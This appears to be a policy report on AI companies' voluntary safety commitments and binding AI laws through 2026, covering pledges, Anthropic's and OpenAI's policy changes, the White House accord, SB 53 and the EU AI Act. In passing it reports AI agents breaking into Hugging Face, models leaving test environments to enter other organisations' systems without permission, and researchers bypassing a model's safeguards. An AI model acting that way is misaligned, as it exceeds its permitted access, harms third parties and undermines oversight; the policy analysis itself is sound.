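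The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those that signed in September. These are almost the same comparison, because all six forum members were among the seven July signatories. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already suited the early signatories' businesses. If so, those companies might have behaved the same way without the forum or the promises.

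The promises also suited some companies poorly. Several signatories mostly used other companies' models, so they had few model weights of their own to protect. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise promises for each kind of company, followed by a public report on what the company did. The White House had not asked for such a report or created a way to monitor progress.

### The Seoul promises of 2024

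The next set of promises came at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, to explain how they would stay below it, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't. Twenty companies eventually signed, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

They also promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting out these limits and procedures, in time for a summit in France in February 2025. By November of that year, 12 of the 20 had done so, including the leading American developers. The other eight included all three Chinese signatories, one of which was Zhipu (now Z.ai). The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of the 12 frameworks in 2025, which suggests that the public deadline had some effect.

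Publishing a document is probably the easiest of the Seoul promises to keep, yet two-fifths of the signatories had broken it nine months after the deadline. They faced no formal penalty. Most were not among the companies with the strongest models, so the immediate danger may have been small, but a common standard is supposed to cover companies that would not act without one.

The published frameworks leave companies a lot of freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed all 12 against 65 criteria, which drew on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which Stelling and colleagues thought might be natural in such a young field. They were more troubled by vague wording, which makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its promise.

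Companies that care about their reputation have a reason to keep their safety promises vague. Suppose one company promises "appropriate safeguards" for "high-risk" models, and another promises to withhold any model that doubles a beginner's chance of completing a certain dangerous laboratory task. If both release a model that does this, the second company looks worse because it has clearly broken its promise, while the first can still decide what its words mean.

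### How the promises changed under competition

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

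Anthropic (2026) announced that it was keeping what had worked, improving the policy where necessary and making its decisions more transparent. It justified the change partly by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*), which could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused. In a statement reported by Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also cited stronger competition and the lack of effective regulation.

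Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans, and an appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors. In this version, Anthropic gave up a promise about its own conduct but added promises about disclosure, which provide for regular risk reports and for outside experts to review them.

The argument that one lab pausing alone would make the world less safe is plausible but unproven. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone reduces the danger a little, but the labs differ only in speed, whereas Anthropic assumes that its rivals are less careful. Whether a pause by Anthropic would help or harm then depends on how much less careful they are, which nobody has measured.

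OpenAI had already made its safeguards depend partly on what its rivals did. In April 2025 it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which tests and safeguards its models need, under which it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it confirmed that the danger had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, checked that the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully, and remained more protective than the other developer.

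The last condition could allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards considerably. If its filters blocked 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival released an equally capable model that blocked 60 per cent, OpenAI could drop to 61 per cent and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent such a drop, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

The clause has some logic, since an extra source of dangerous help matters less once people can get the same help elsewhere. Sellers in the mouse experiment had the same excuse. If every developer had such a clause, one careless release could lead all of them to lower their safeguards, and each could say that its own change made little difference.

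The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had also hurried its testing, giving some testers less than a week to examine a forthcoming model, whereas testers of GPT-4 had had six months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests. Many tests may indeed be more efficient, but one person who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

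In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months earlier. According to company emails the newspaper had seen, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. The emails are better evidence than an anonymous complaint, but they come from one newspaper's account of one company, and they can't show that slower testing would have prevented the break-in.

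### Selection, revision or better judgement

The record so far gives little support to the selection claim. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored highest for keeping the 2023 promises and got the best safety grades in 2026, when they were still among the most successful developers. But their success may have caused their better scores, as Shleifer's theory of ethical conduct would predict, because a rich company can afford more safety researchers and lawyers.

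Anthropic's change fits another part of Shleifer's theory better. The company weakened its own promise and named competition as a reason, though it hadn't lost its place to a careless rival. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The fear of losing ground can thus change how a careful company behaves.

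Anthropic can reply that the policy was always meant to change. It calls its approach "iterative" and publishes old versions of the policy, often with the changes marked. By July 2026 it had issued nine versions, five of them since February. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes every few months, and keeping the old versions public lets critics see what was removed.

This explains why Anthropic revised its policy but not why it dropped the guarantee. Its main argument for dropping it was about what rivals would do during a pause. New evidence that AI was less dangerous would have been a reason to drop it whatever rivals were doing. Anthropic had also hoped the industry would agree on the risks by the time it revised the policy, but that had not happened. The promise therefore depended on other companies following, so it was not a full guarantee.

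Some readers doubt that Anthropic ever promised to pause alone. In the discussion of the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter revisited an earlier essay about such commitments. The commenter conceded that it said nothing explicit about a unilateral pause, but thought it would be odd to read "if needed, we will delay" as having an unstated exception for when rivals didn't delay. The essay had also warned that such promises might be too hard to enforce across the industry, leaving only responsible companies following them.

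Whatever the first version of its policy meant, Anthropic had also signed the Seoul promise not to develop a model if it couldn't keep the risk below its limits. That promise makes no exception for when a rival carries on developing. Anthropic could still comply with the wording, because each company sets its own limits, but its new argument against pausing on its own is hard to reconcile with it.

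A member of Anthropic's board defended the change as better judgement. The old policy had a simple trigger, and the board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". This argument has some merit, because the people who wrote the trigger in 2023 couldn't know what tests would be available in 2026, and a rule that stops a harmless model wastes money and may let a worse developer take the lead.

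An AI company has reason to make binding safety commitments in advance, because its judgement may be unreliable once a rival is close behind and investors are waiting for the next model. At that point, it gains from deciding that a pause is unnecessary, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it made that decision honestly.

Anthropic's own account is that competition was at least part of the reason for the change. The other explanations may also be true, but nobody can say how much each contributed, or whether Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy. The three other highest-ranked developers weakened their pledges to pause over a similar period. This suggests a common pressure more than one company changing its mind, although companies also copy one another's policies.

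This makes Plant's counterclaim harder to defend. Anthropic's founders set out to make AI safe, but the company says it can't hold back alone. Semafor reported that Anthropic's chief executive and the head of Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, also asks for federal rules and notes that only the government can draw on classified intelligence.

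Companies give up little by making such appeals, and can use them as an excuse to carry on until there is a rule. The appeals would be stronger evidence if companies also supported particular rules that reduced their own profits. But they fit Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms may race only because they expect their rivals to.

### Costly steps that no law required

Companies have sometimes voluntarily put safety ahead of commercial advantage. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known company in the industry. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available AI had narrowed by then.

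This is one of the clearest cases of restraint by a frontier developer, and it may have lost Anthropic the chance to be first in a very large market. It also fits the race models, since Anthropic held back while it was not behind its rivals and stopped holding back after one of them had taken the lead.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had. The safeguards were designed for models that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 needed them, but applied them anyway. Earlier that year it had reported that one version of the filters it was developing increased the computing needed to run a model by about 24 per cent. The safeguards came from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so a written promise probably did affect the company's conduct. But they made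 the model more expensive to run and didn't prevent its release.

Although no law required it, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, direct access to their models. The other 14 signatories had all promised to work towards sharing non-public safety information with the government, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that any of them had shared any.

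Several companies have disclosed embarrassing incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic reported four cases in which its models left a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments. Such disclosures can be expensive, and OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over Hugging Face.

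These disclosures may not have been voluntary. The organisations whose systems the models entered might have found out and gone public themselves, and California had begun to require developers to report some serious incidents to the state. Still, the companies published more than they would have if they had cared only about their short-term reputation.

In these cases companies accepted higher running costs, outside testing and bad publicity, but the one step that put a company's competitive position at risk ended within a year. The cases are too few to establish a rule, and the companies chose which ones to publicise. Still, the cases suggest that companies take voluntary safety measures further when the measures don't threaten their competitive position.

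### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Reporters called Musk's company xAI in September, and the White House called it SpaceX in December. Only five of the 16 companies that had made the 2023 promises signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the better performers in 2023, did not.

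The accord is two pages long and asks for four layers of control, which Mascellino summarises:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use. The controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
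3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the auditors and from the teams running the controls, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a set of voluntary commitments. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

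Trump expected AI companies to police one another because their businesses would be at stake if something went wrong. Nuclear operators policed one another under similar conditions, but they shared the cost of one another's accidents, and a federal regulator backed up their self-policing. If an AI company causes an accident, its rivals might suffer from new regulation or public anger, but they might also gain its customers.

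The accord at first contained no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five deadlines that the White House announced after a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

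*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as calling these "minimum internal standards". They are not minimum standards in Nešić's sense, because the companies set them, either alone or at the regular meetings where the accord has them agree on good practice. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, said that the companies' leaders had also drafted the accord's principles. On the scale from private conscience to law, this is a voluntary code, with the government as host and witness.

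Each company also selects its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might give an experienced team free access to its systems, while the other might hire the firm that designed its controls and ask it to examine a few of them. Desai's firm sells AI audits and could profit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the accord does leave these matters undefined.

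Under the accord, companies choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did, but the factories answered to a regulator and the accord provides none. It also sets no date for auditors to finish their work, and none of the five deadlines requires a company to publish the auditors' findings. If Gan's modelling is right, even good audits would reduce the danger much less than a common limit on speed.

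The accord improves on the 2023 promises in some ways. It covers fewer companies, most of which build the most powerful models, and it has deadlines within a few months. It also makes particular people responsible, since directors who have received an auditor's written warning can't easily claim later that they didn't know. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions unanswered.

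The government may still ask for more. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that its AI task force adopted a charter in October 2026 and has 120 days to work out how to handle the technology. The task force has asked the president's science advisers to evaluate the risks in three areas, one of which is the control of models and accountability for them.

### What public documents leave out

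Like the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Wang and colleagues couldn't distinguish a company that did nothing from one that did a great deal without disclosing it. A company that describes its work well and at length in public will therefore score better than an equally careful one that doesn't. Some companies can't publish everything they do because the information belongs partly to a government or another company.

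Published policies don't show how a company applies them. Staff might decide what counts as a failure after seeing the results, and an outsider who reads that a model passed wouldn't know they had done so. Outsiders also can't see models that a company uses only internally, unless the company describes them. Its engineers may rely on these models for months before the public hears of them.

Executives who decide not to train a model because it looks too dangerous may also keep that decision secret, since announcing it would show rivals what is possible. The public record therefore leaves out some of the best conduct as well as some of the worst.

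Leaks and lawsuits fill a few of the gaps. The public learned of the emails about hurried testing at OpenAI from a newspaper, not a safety report. But employees are much more likely to leak evidence of a scandal than of a test that went well, so leaks give a distorted picture of how often companies cut corners. Leaks also depend on employees willing to risk their careers.

The government doesn't always tell the public what it knows. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government agreed a voluntary framework with the leading developers in August 2026 and kept the rules private. Smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. Without access to the rules, competitors can't meet the standard and customers can't use it to compare companies.

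The accord's auditors could find out much of the missing information, including how long tests took and which warnings managers overruled. Under the accord, their reports go to a committee of the company's own board.

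## What binding AI rules have changed so far

Companies could drop their voluntary promises without penalty, but the European Union and California now have laws that bind frontier developers, and New York's is due to take effect in January 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a consensus forming around one requirement, that developers publish a safety framework and carry it out.

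That is weaker than the minimum standard Nešić had in mind. A law could set the same level of safety for everyone by forbidding any company to release a model that doubles a beginner's chance of completing a certain dangerous laboratory task. Or it could require each company to choose a limit, publish it and keep to it. One company could then withhold any model that doubles the beginner's chance, while another withholds only a model that multiplies it by ten, and both would be obeying the law.

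California and New York each came close to limiting how much risk a released AI model could pose. SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a bill with a similar ban in 2025, but the governor negotiated the ban's removal before the bill became law. Courts, not companies, would have decided what "unreasonable" meant. California passed SB 53 instead, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called much narrower than the vetoed bill.

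| Law | What developers must do | Who checks | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data; for the most advanced models, also assess and reduce serious risks | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents | The attorney general; the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports | $1 million per violation |
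| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with less time to report incidents | The Department of Financial Services and the attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

For a company with revenue of $10 billion a year, the largest European fine is $300 million, or about 11 days' revenue. California's largest fine is $1 million, which the company earns in less than an hour. A company could be fined for several violations, and a public finding that it broke the law would hurt its reputation, but the American fines alone are too small to outweigh the value of releasing a model a week early.

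### California and New York

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and places its heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* explains that the law targets catastrophic risks, such as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

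SB 53's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a policy of "trust but verify". Experts wrote the report at Governor Newsom's request after he vetoed SB 1047. Companies know the most about their models, so the law lets them design their own safeguards and gives the state some ways to check their claims. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later rules and thinks California still needs to improve its ability to evaluate models.

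Before California's SB 53, companies decided for themselves whether to publish a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that they did so inconsistently, and that no major developer published risk assessments for models it used only internally. The law now requires developers to publish reports on new models. Anthropic published a framework written for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. For models used internally, large developers only have to send the state a summary of their assessments, so outsiders can't see whether practice has improved.

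SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The law lets a developer change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It therefore stops a company from quietly ignoring its framework, but not from adopting a weaker one. It also gives companies another reason to be vague, because breaking a precise promise can now cost them money.

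Whether a company has broken SB 53 can depend on how its own published framework is worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such a model. OpenAI denied any breach, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. SB 53 makes this more than an argument about a broken promise, because a court could in principle decide what the framework required, though no enforcement case under the law has come to light.

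SB 53 also failed to cover the best-known AI accident of its first year, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured. Legislators had imagined deaths and billion-dollar losses, but the first serious case was a break-in at another company. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed bill, considers the gap a mistake.

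Employees might report what the law doesn't require companies to disclose. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

New York's law requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened. It can't have changed much yet, except by leading companies to prepare for it. Illinois passed a similar law with some additional requirements in mid-2026 (KPMG, 2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their users are. If they do, New York's deadline could in effect replace California's.

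### The European Union

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the AI Office began on 2 August 2026 to enforce the rules on documentation, copyright and training data. Providers of the most advanced models also have to address the risks of harmful manipulation and loss of human control, and risks to cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

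Companies can show they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, although it still has to obey the Act. Under the code, each company should decide in advance what level of risk it would find unacceptable, and should not go ahead if it can't stay below that level.

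The EU AI Act's approach resembles California's, but the Act requires companies to reduce serious risks, so the AI Office can reject a plan as inadequate. In California, a weak plan is lawful if the company follows it. The European rule therefore comes closer to setting a required level of safety, although nobody has quantified that level. Only the Act's bans clearly set such a level, by prohibiting practices such as certain forms of social scoring regardless of a company's plan.

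The AI Office can now demand access to a model, but its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The unit has to evaluate models from companies on several continents, some of which release new versions every few weeks. The effect of the office's new power will depend largely on whether it tests models itself or mostly reads what companies send it.

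In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI. Some will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. The duties on companies that train general models are already in force. The delay therefore at least avoids setting a weak minimum standard for downstream firms alone, which backfires in Laufer and colleagues' model. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the 2026 changes more cosmetic than real, because they delayed the rules without fixing the problem.

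It is hard to find a change in companies' conduct that the Act clearly caused, other than signing the code, which exists because of the Act. The average score in Stanford's transparency index fell in 2025, the year the documentation duties began. The index covers different things from the Act, and companies give much of the required documentation to regulators and business customers, not the public. Still, there is no sign that the Act has made the industry more open to outsiders.

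### The US government's decisions in June 2026

The US federal government has no comparable law, yet it changed companies' conduct within days. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

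The order covers models with advanced abilities in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. The order also states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't immediately check its users' nationality, so it suspended access to both models for everyone.

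Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do this too.

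Administration officials quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gave a different account. They said that the workaround had opened up Mythos's full hacking abilities and that Anthropic hadn't taken their concerns seriously. A source close to the company replied that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes, without giving details, and that it had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government didn't disclose its evidence or the threshold that Fable had crossed, so outsiders can't tell whether the order was justified.

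On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more programming requests that were harmless. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for the testers' research.

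OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It had planned an open launch but limited the release at the government's request. OpenAI told customers that it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default. The government allowed a broad launch on 8 July.

OpenAI's own safety policy would have permitted a wider release of GPT-5.6, because the model's strongest version had not reached the policy's critical level for cybersecurity (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its published framework but doesn't require the company to be stricter than that framework. OpenAI agreed to stagger the release because the federal government asked it to.

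### Why critics call this licensing

For 18 days in June, Anthropic needed permission before it could sell its models abroad, as a company would under a licensing system. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, he announced that exporting the models no longer required a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

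OpenAI needed no licence and described its restraint as voluntary. But it agreed to that restraint two weeks after the government had used export controls against Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. After that, any developer that received a request had to consider what the government might do if it refused. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that no single step amounted to licensing, but that the steps together did.

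Critics on the right also object to the government's role in AI releases. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June order as, in effect, a mandatory system of advance approval. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who proposed private regulators for AI, argued that the informal regime had no consistent rules or firm limits on state power, according to Roytburg and Nolan. The White House denies that it approves releases, but *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a July CNBC report, cites two people who said that officials were choosing which companies could use new models.

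Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that the president couldn't create a compulsory permit system without statutory authority, and expected courts to block one. A company can challenge a permit rule in court, but has little to challenge if it has agreed to a request.

Case-by-case decisions can also weaken the incentive to invest in safety. Suppose a ban on a model would cost a company 100 units, and better safeguards would cost 10. Under a published standard, the safeguards might cut the chance of a ban from 30 per cent to almost nothing, saving the company nearly 30 units on average. If officials decide by unpublished criteria, the same safeguards might cut the chance only to 25 per cent, saving 5 units on average. The company would then do better without them, and might get more for its money by building relationships with officials.

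Anthropic says it had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours with the American and British governments and outside firms, but it still lost the model three days after release. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) observed that without clear rules, companies end up dealing with personalities and politics as much as policy. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that Saif Khan, an adviser in the Biden administration, called the system "opaque" and "almost vibes-based", and that some in the industry even wanted Biden-style regulation back.

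The government has not published a procedure that sets out who decides, how soon, and how a company can appeal. It finished its framework in August but kept it private, and in October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered. Officials can fairly say that they dealt with an apparent flaw in a new model within days, even though Congress had passed no law. A detailed public test of hacking ability could also help attackers, or help developers train a model to pass. But these points don't explain why there is no published procedure.

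Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the June order could become a workable system and that its main fault was being voluntary. Anthropic took a similar view, even on the day it lost its models. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based in law. So the dispute is largely about who sets the conditions and whether companies can read them beforehand.

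### Stalled bills in Congress

US senators tried to write a binding AI law in September 2026. They discussed a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). It would have set a real minimum standard, although a court or an official would have had to decide which steps were reasonable.

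The bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September, the day the companies signed the White House accord. Everett and Gold (2026) reported doubts in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators could even introduce a bill before the November election. Meanwhile, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

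A Republican objection blocked Virginia Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill, but the Senate passed two of his other bills, on less contentious subjects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

A discussion draft in the House, the Great American AI Act, would require independent third-party assessments of developers. It would also override state and local laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Its effect on minimum standards would depend on the final text, because a weak federal law that overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

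### Objections to regulation in practice

SB 53 gives some support to the fear of regulatory capture. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. The same few experts also move between government, companies and research. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Ball and Michael Chen all worked on the Carnegie report about implementing SB 53. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, Ball has joined OpenAI, and Chen has joined the California office that receives incident reports.

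These moves don't prove that anyone bent a rule, and an office that has to interpret reports about AI needs staff who understand it. Companies also have more influence under self-policing, where they write every rule themselves. But lobbying did help turn a law about safety levels into one about disclosure. Regulation by several states offers some protection, because a company that weakens one law may still have to obey a stricter one elsewhere. A federal law that overrides the states would remove that protection and let lobbyists concentrate on one law.

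Both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act support the argument that rules age quickly. SB 53's definition of an incident was too narrow within its first year, and the EU rewrote parts of its Act before they had applied. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, concludes that compulsory transparency is the right starting point when technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A company can update its own plan in a week, whereas a legislature may need years, but the company can weaken its plan just as quickly. A legislature could combine some of that flexibility with some protection against weakening by setting the aim in law and letting an agency revise the tests.

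Political misuse is a more serious concern after 2026 than before. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a government able to delay a developer's revenue can extract concessions, first on safety and later on what a model may say. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model and denying it to the other. No one has shown that the Commerce Department had a political motive, but one is harder to rule out because the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when the department acted.

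This is a stronger argument against official discretion than against published standards, because a company that has met a published requirement can go to court if an official still refuses it. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but with compulsory disclosure, review by judges and possibly a congressional override. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing regime should include free speech protections, whether or not model weights legally count as speech. Such safeguards would slow the government down, but the delay matters less if officials can act first and defend their decision within days.

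Rules with a fixed cost burden small companies most, as in the example of paperwork that costs 15 units whatever an organisation's size. Legislators have mostly dealt with this by exempting small companies. SB 53 reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the EU's 2026 changes simplify obligations for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. However, a small company with a powerful model can do as much harm as a large one. Informal control creates a different problem for small firms. When about 20 companies got GPT-5.6 first, every other business had to compete without it.

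The hardest objection concerns foreign competition. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by a risk-intelligence firm, warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. Anthropic's tests offer limited evidence for this, since one of the models that found the same flaws as Fable was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If those tests are right, the export controls kept an American model from foreign customers who could still get the reported ability elsewhere.

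A rule about what companies may sell in a market can apply equally to foreign and domestic sellers, as the EU's does, and a duty to publish a safety plan delays a release very little. Neither kind of rule can control what a foreign developer does at home. The objection is therefore weak against disclosure rules but strong against any national rule that makes developers wait, the kind that reduces danger most in Gan's model.

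In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. The survey did not measure whether such rules work.

### Why nobody can estimate the effect yet

By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for 11 months, and the Commission had been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models for four months. By comparison, the studies of Responsible Care used about a decade of data on thousands of plants. Only about a dozen companies train frontier models. If three of them changed their practice after a law took effect, and each was equally likely to get better or worse, all three would improve by chance one time in eight.

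Researchers also lack a comparison group. The largest developers sell in California and Europe wherever they are based, and many apply one policy worldwide. There are very few companies just below SB 53's revenue threshold to compare them with, and those companies differ from OpenAI in many ways besides the law that applies to them. Companies also prepared before the laws took effect, so comparing the months before and after would miss part of any change.

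Too much else happened in the same year to isolate the effect of the laws. Models became far better at hacking, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, the federal government withdrew two models from sale, and six companies signed the White House accord. A developer that tightened its safeguards in September could have been reacting to any of these. The laws also codified some practices that leading developers had already adopted, so a company that complies today may have done the same without them.

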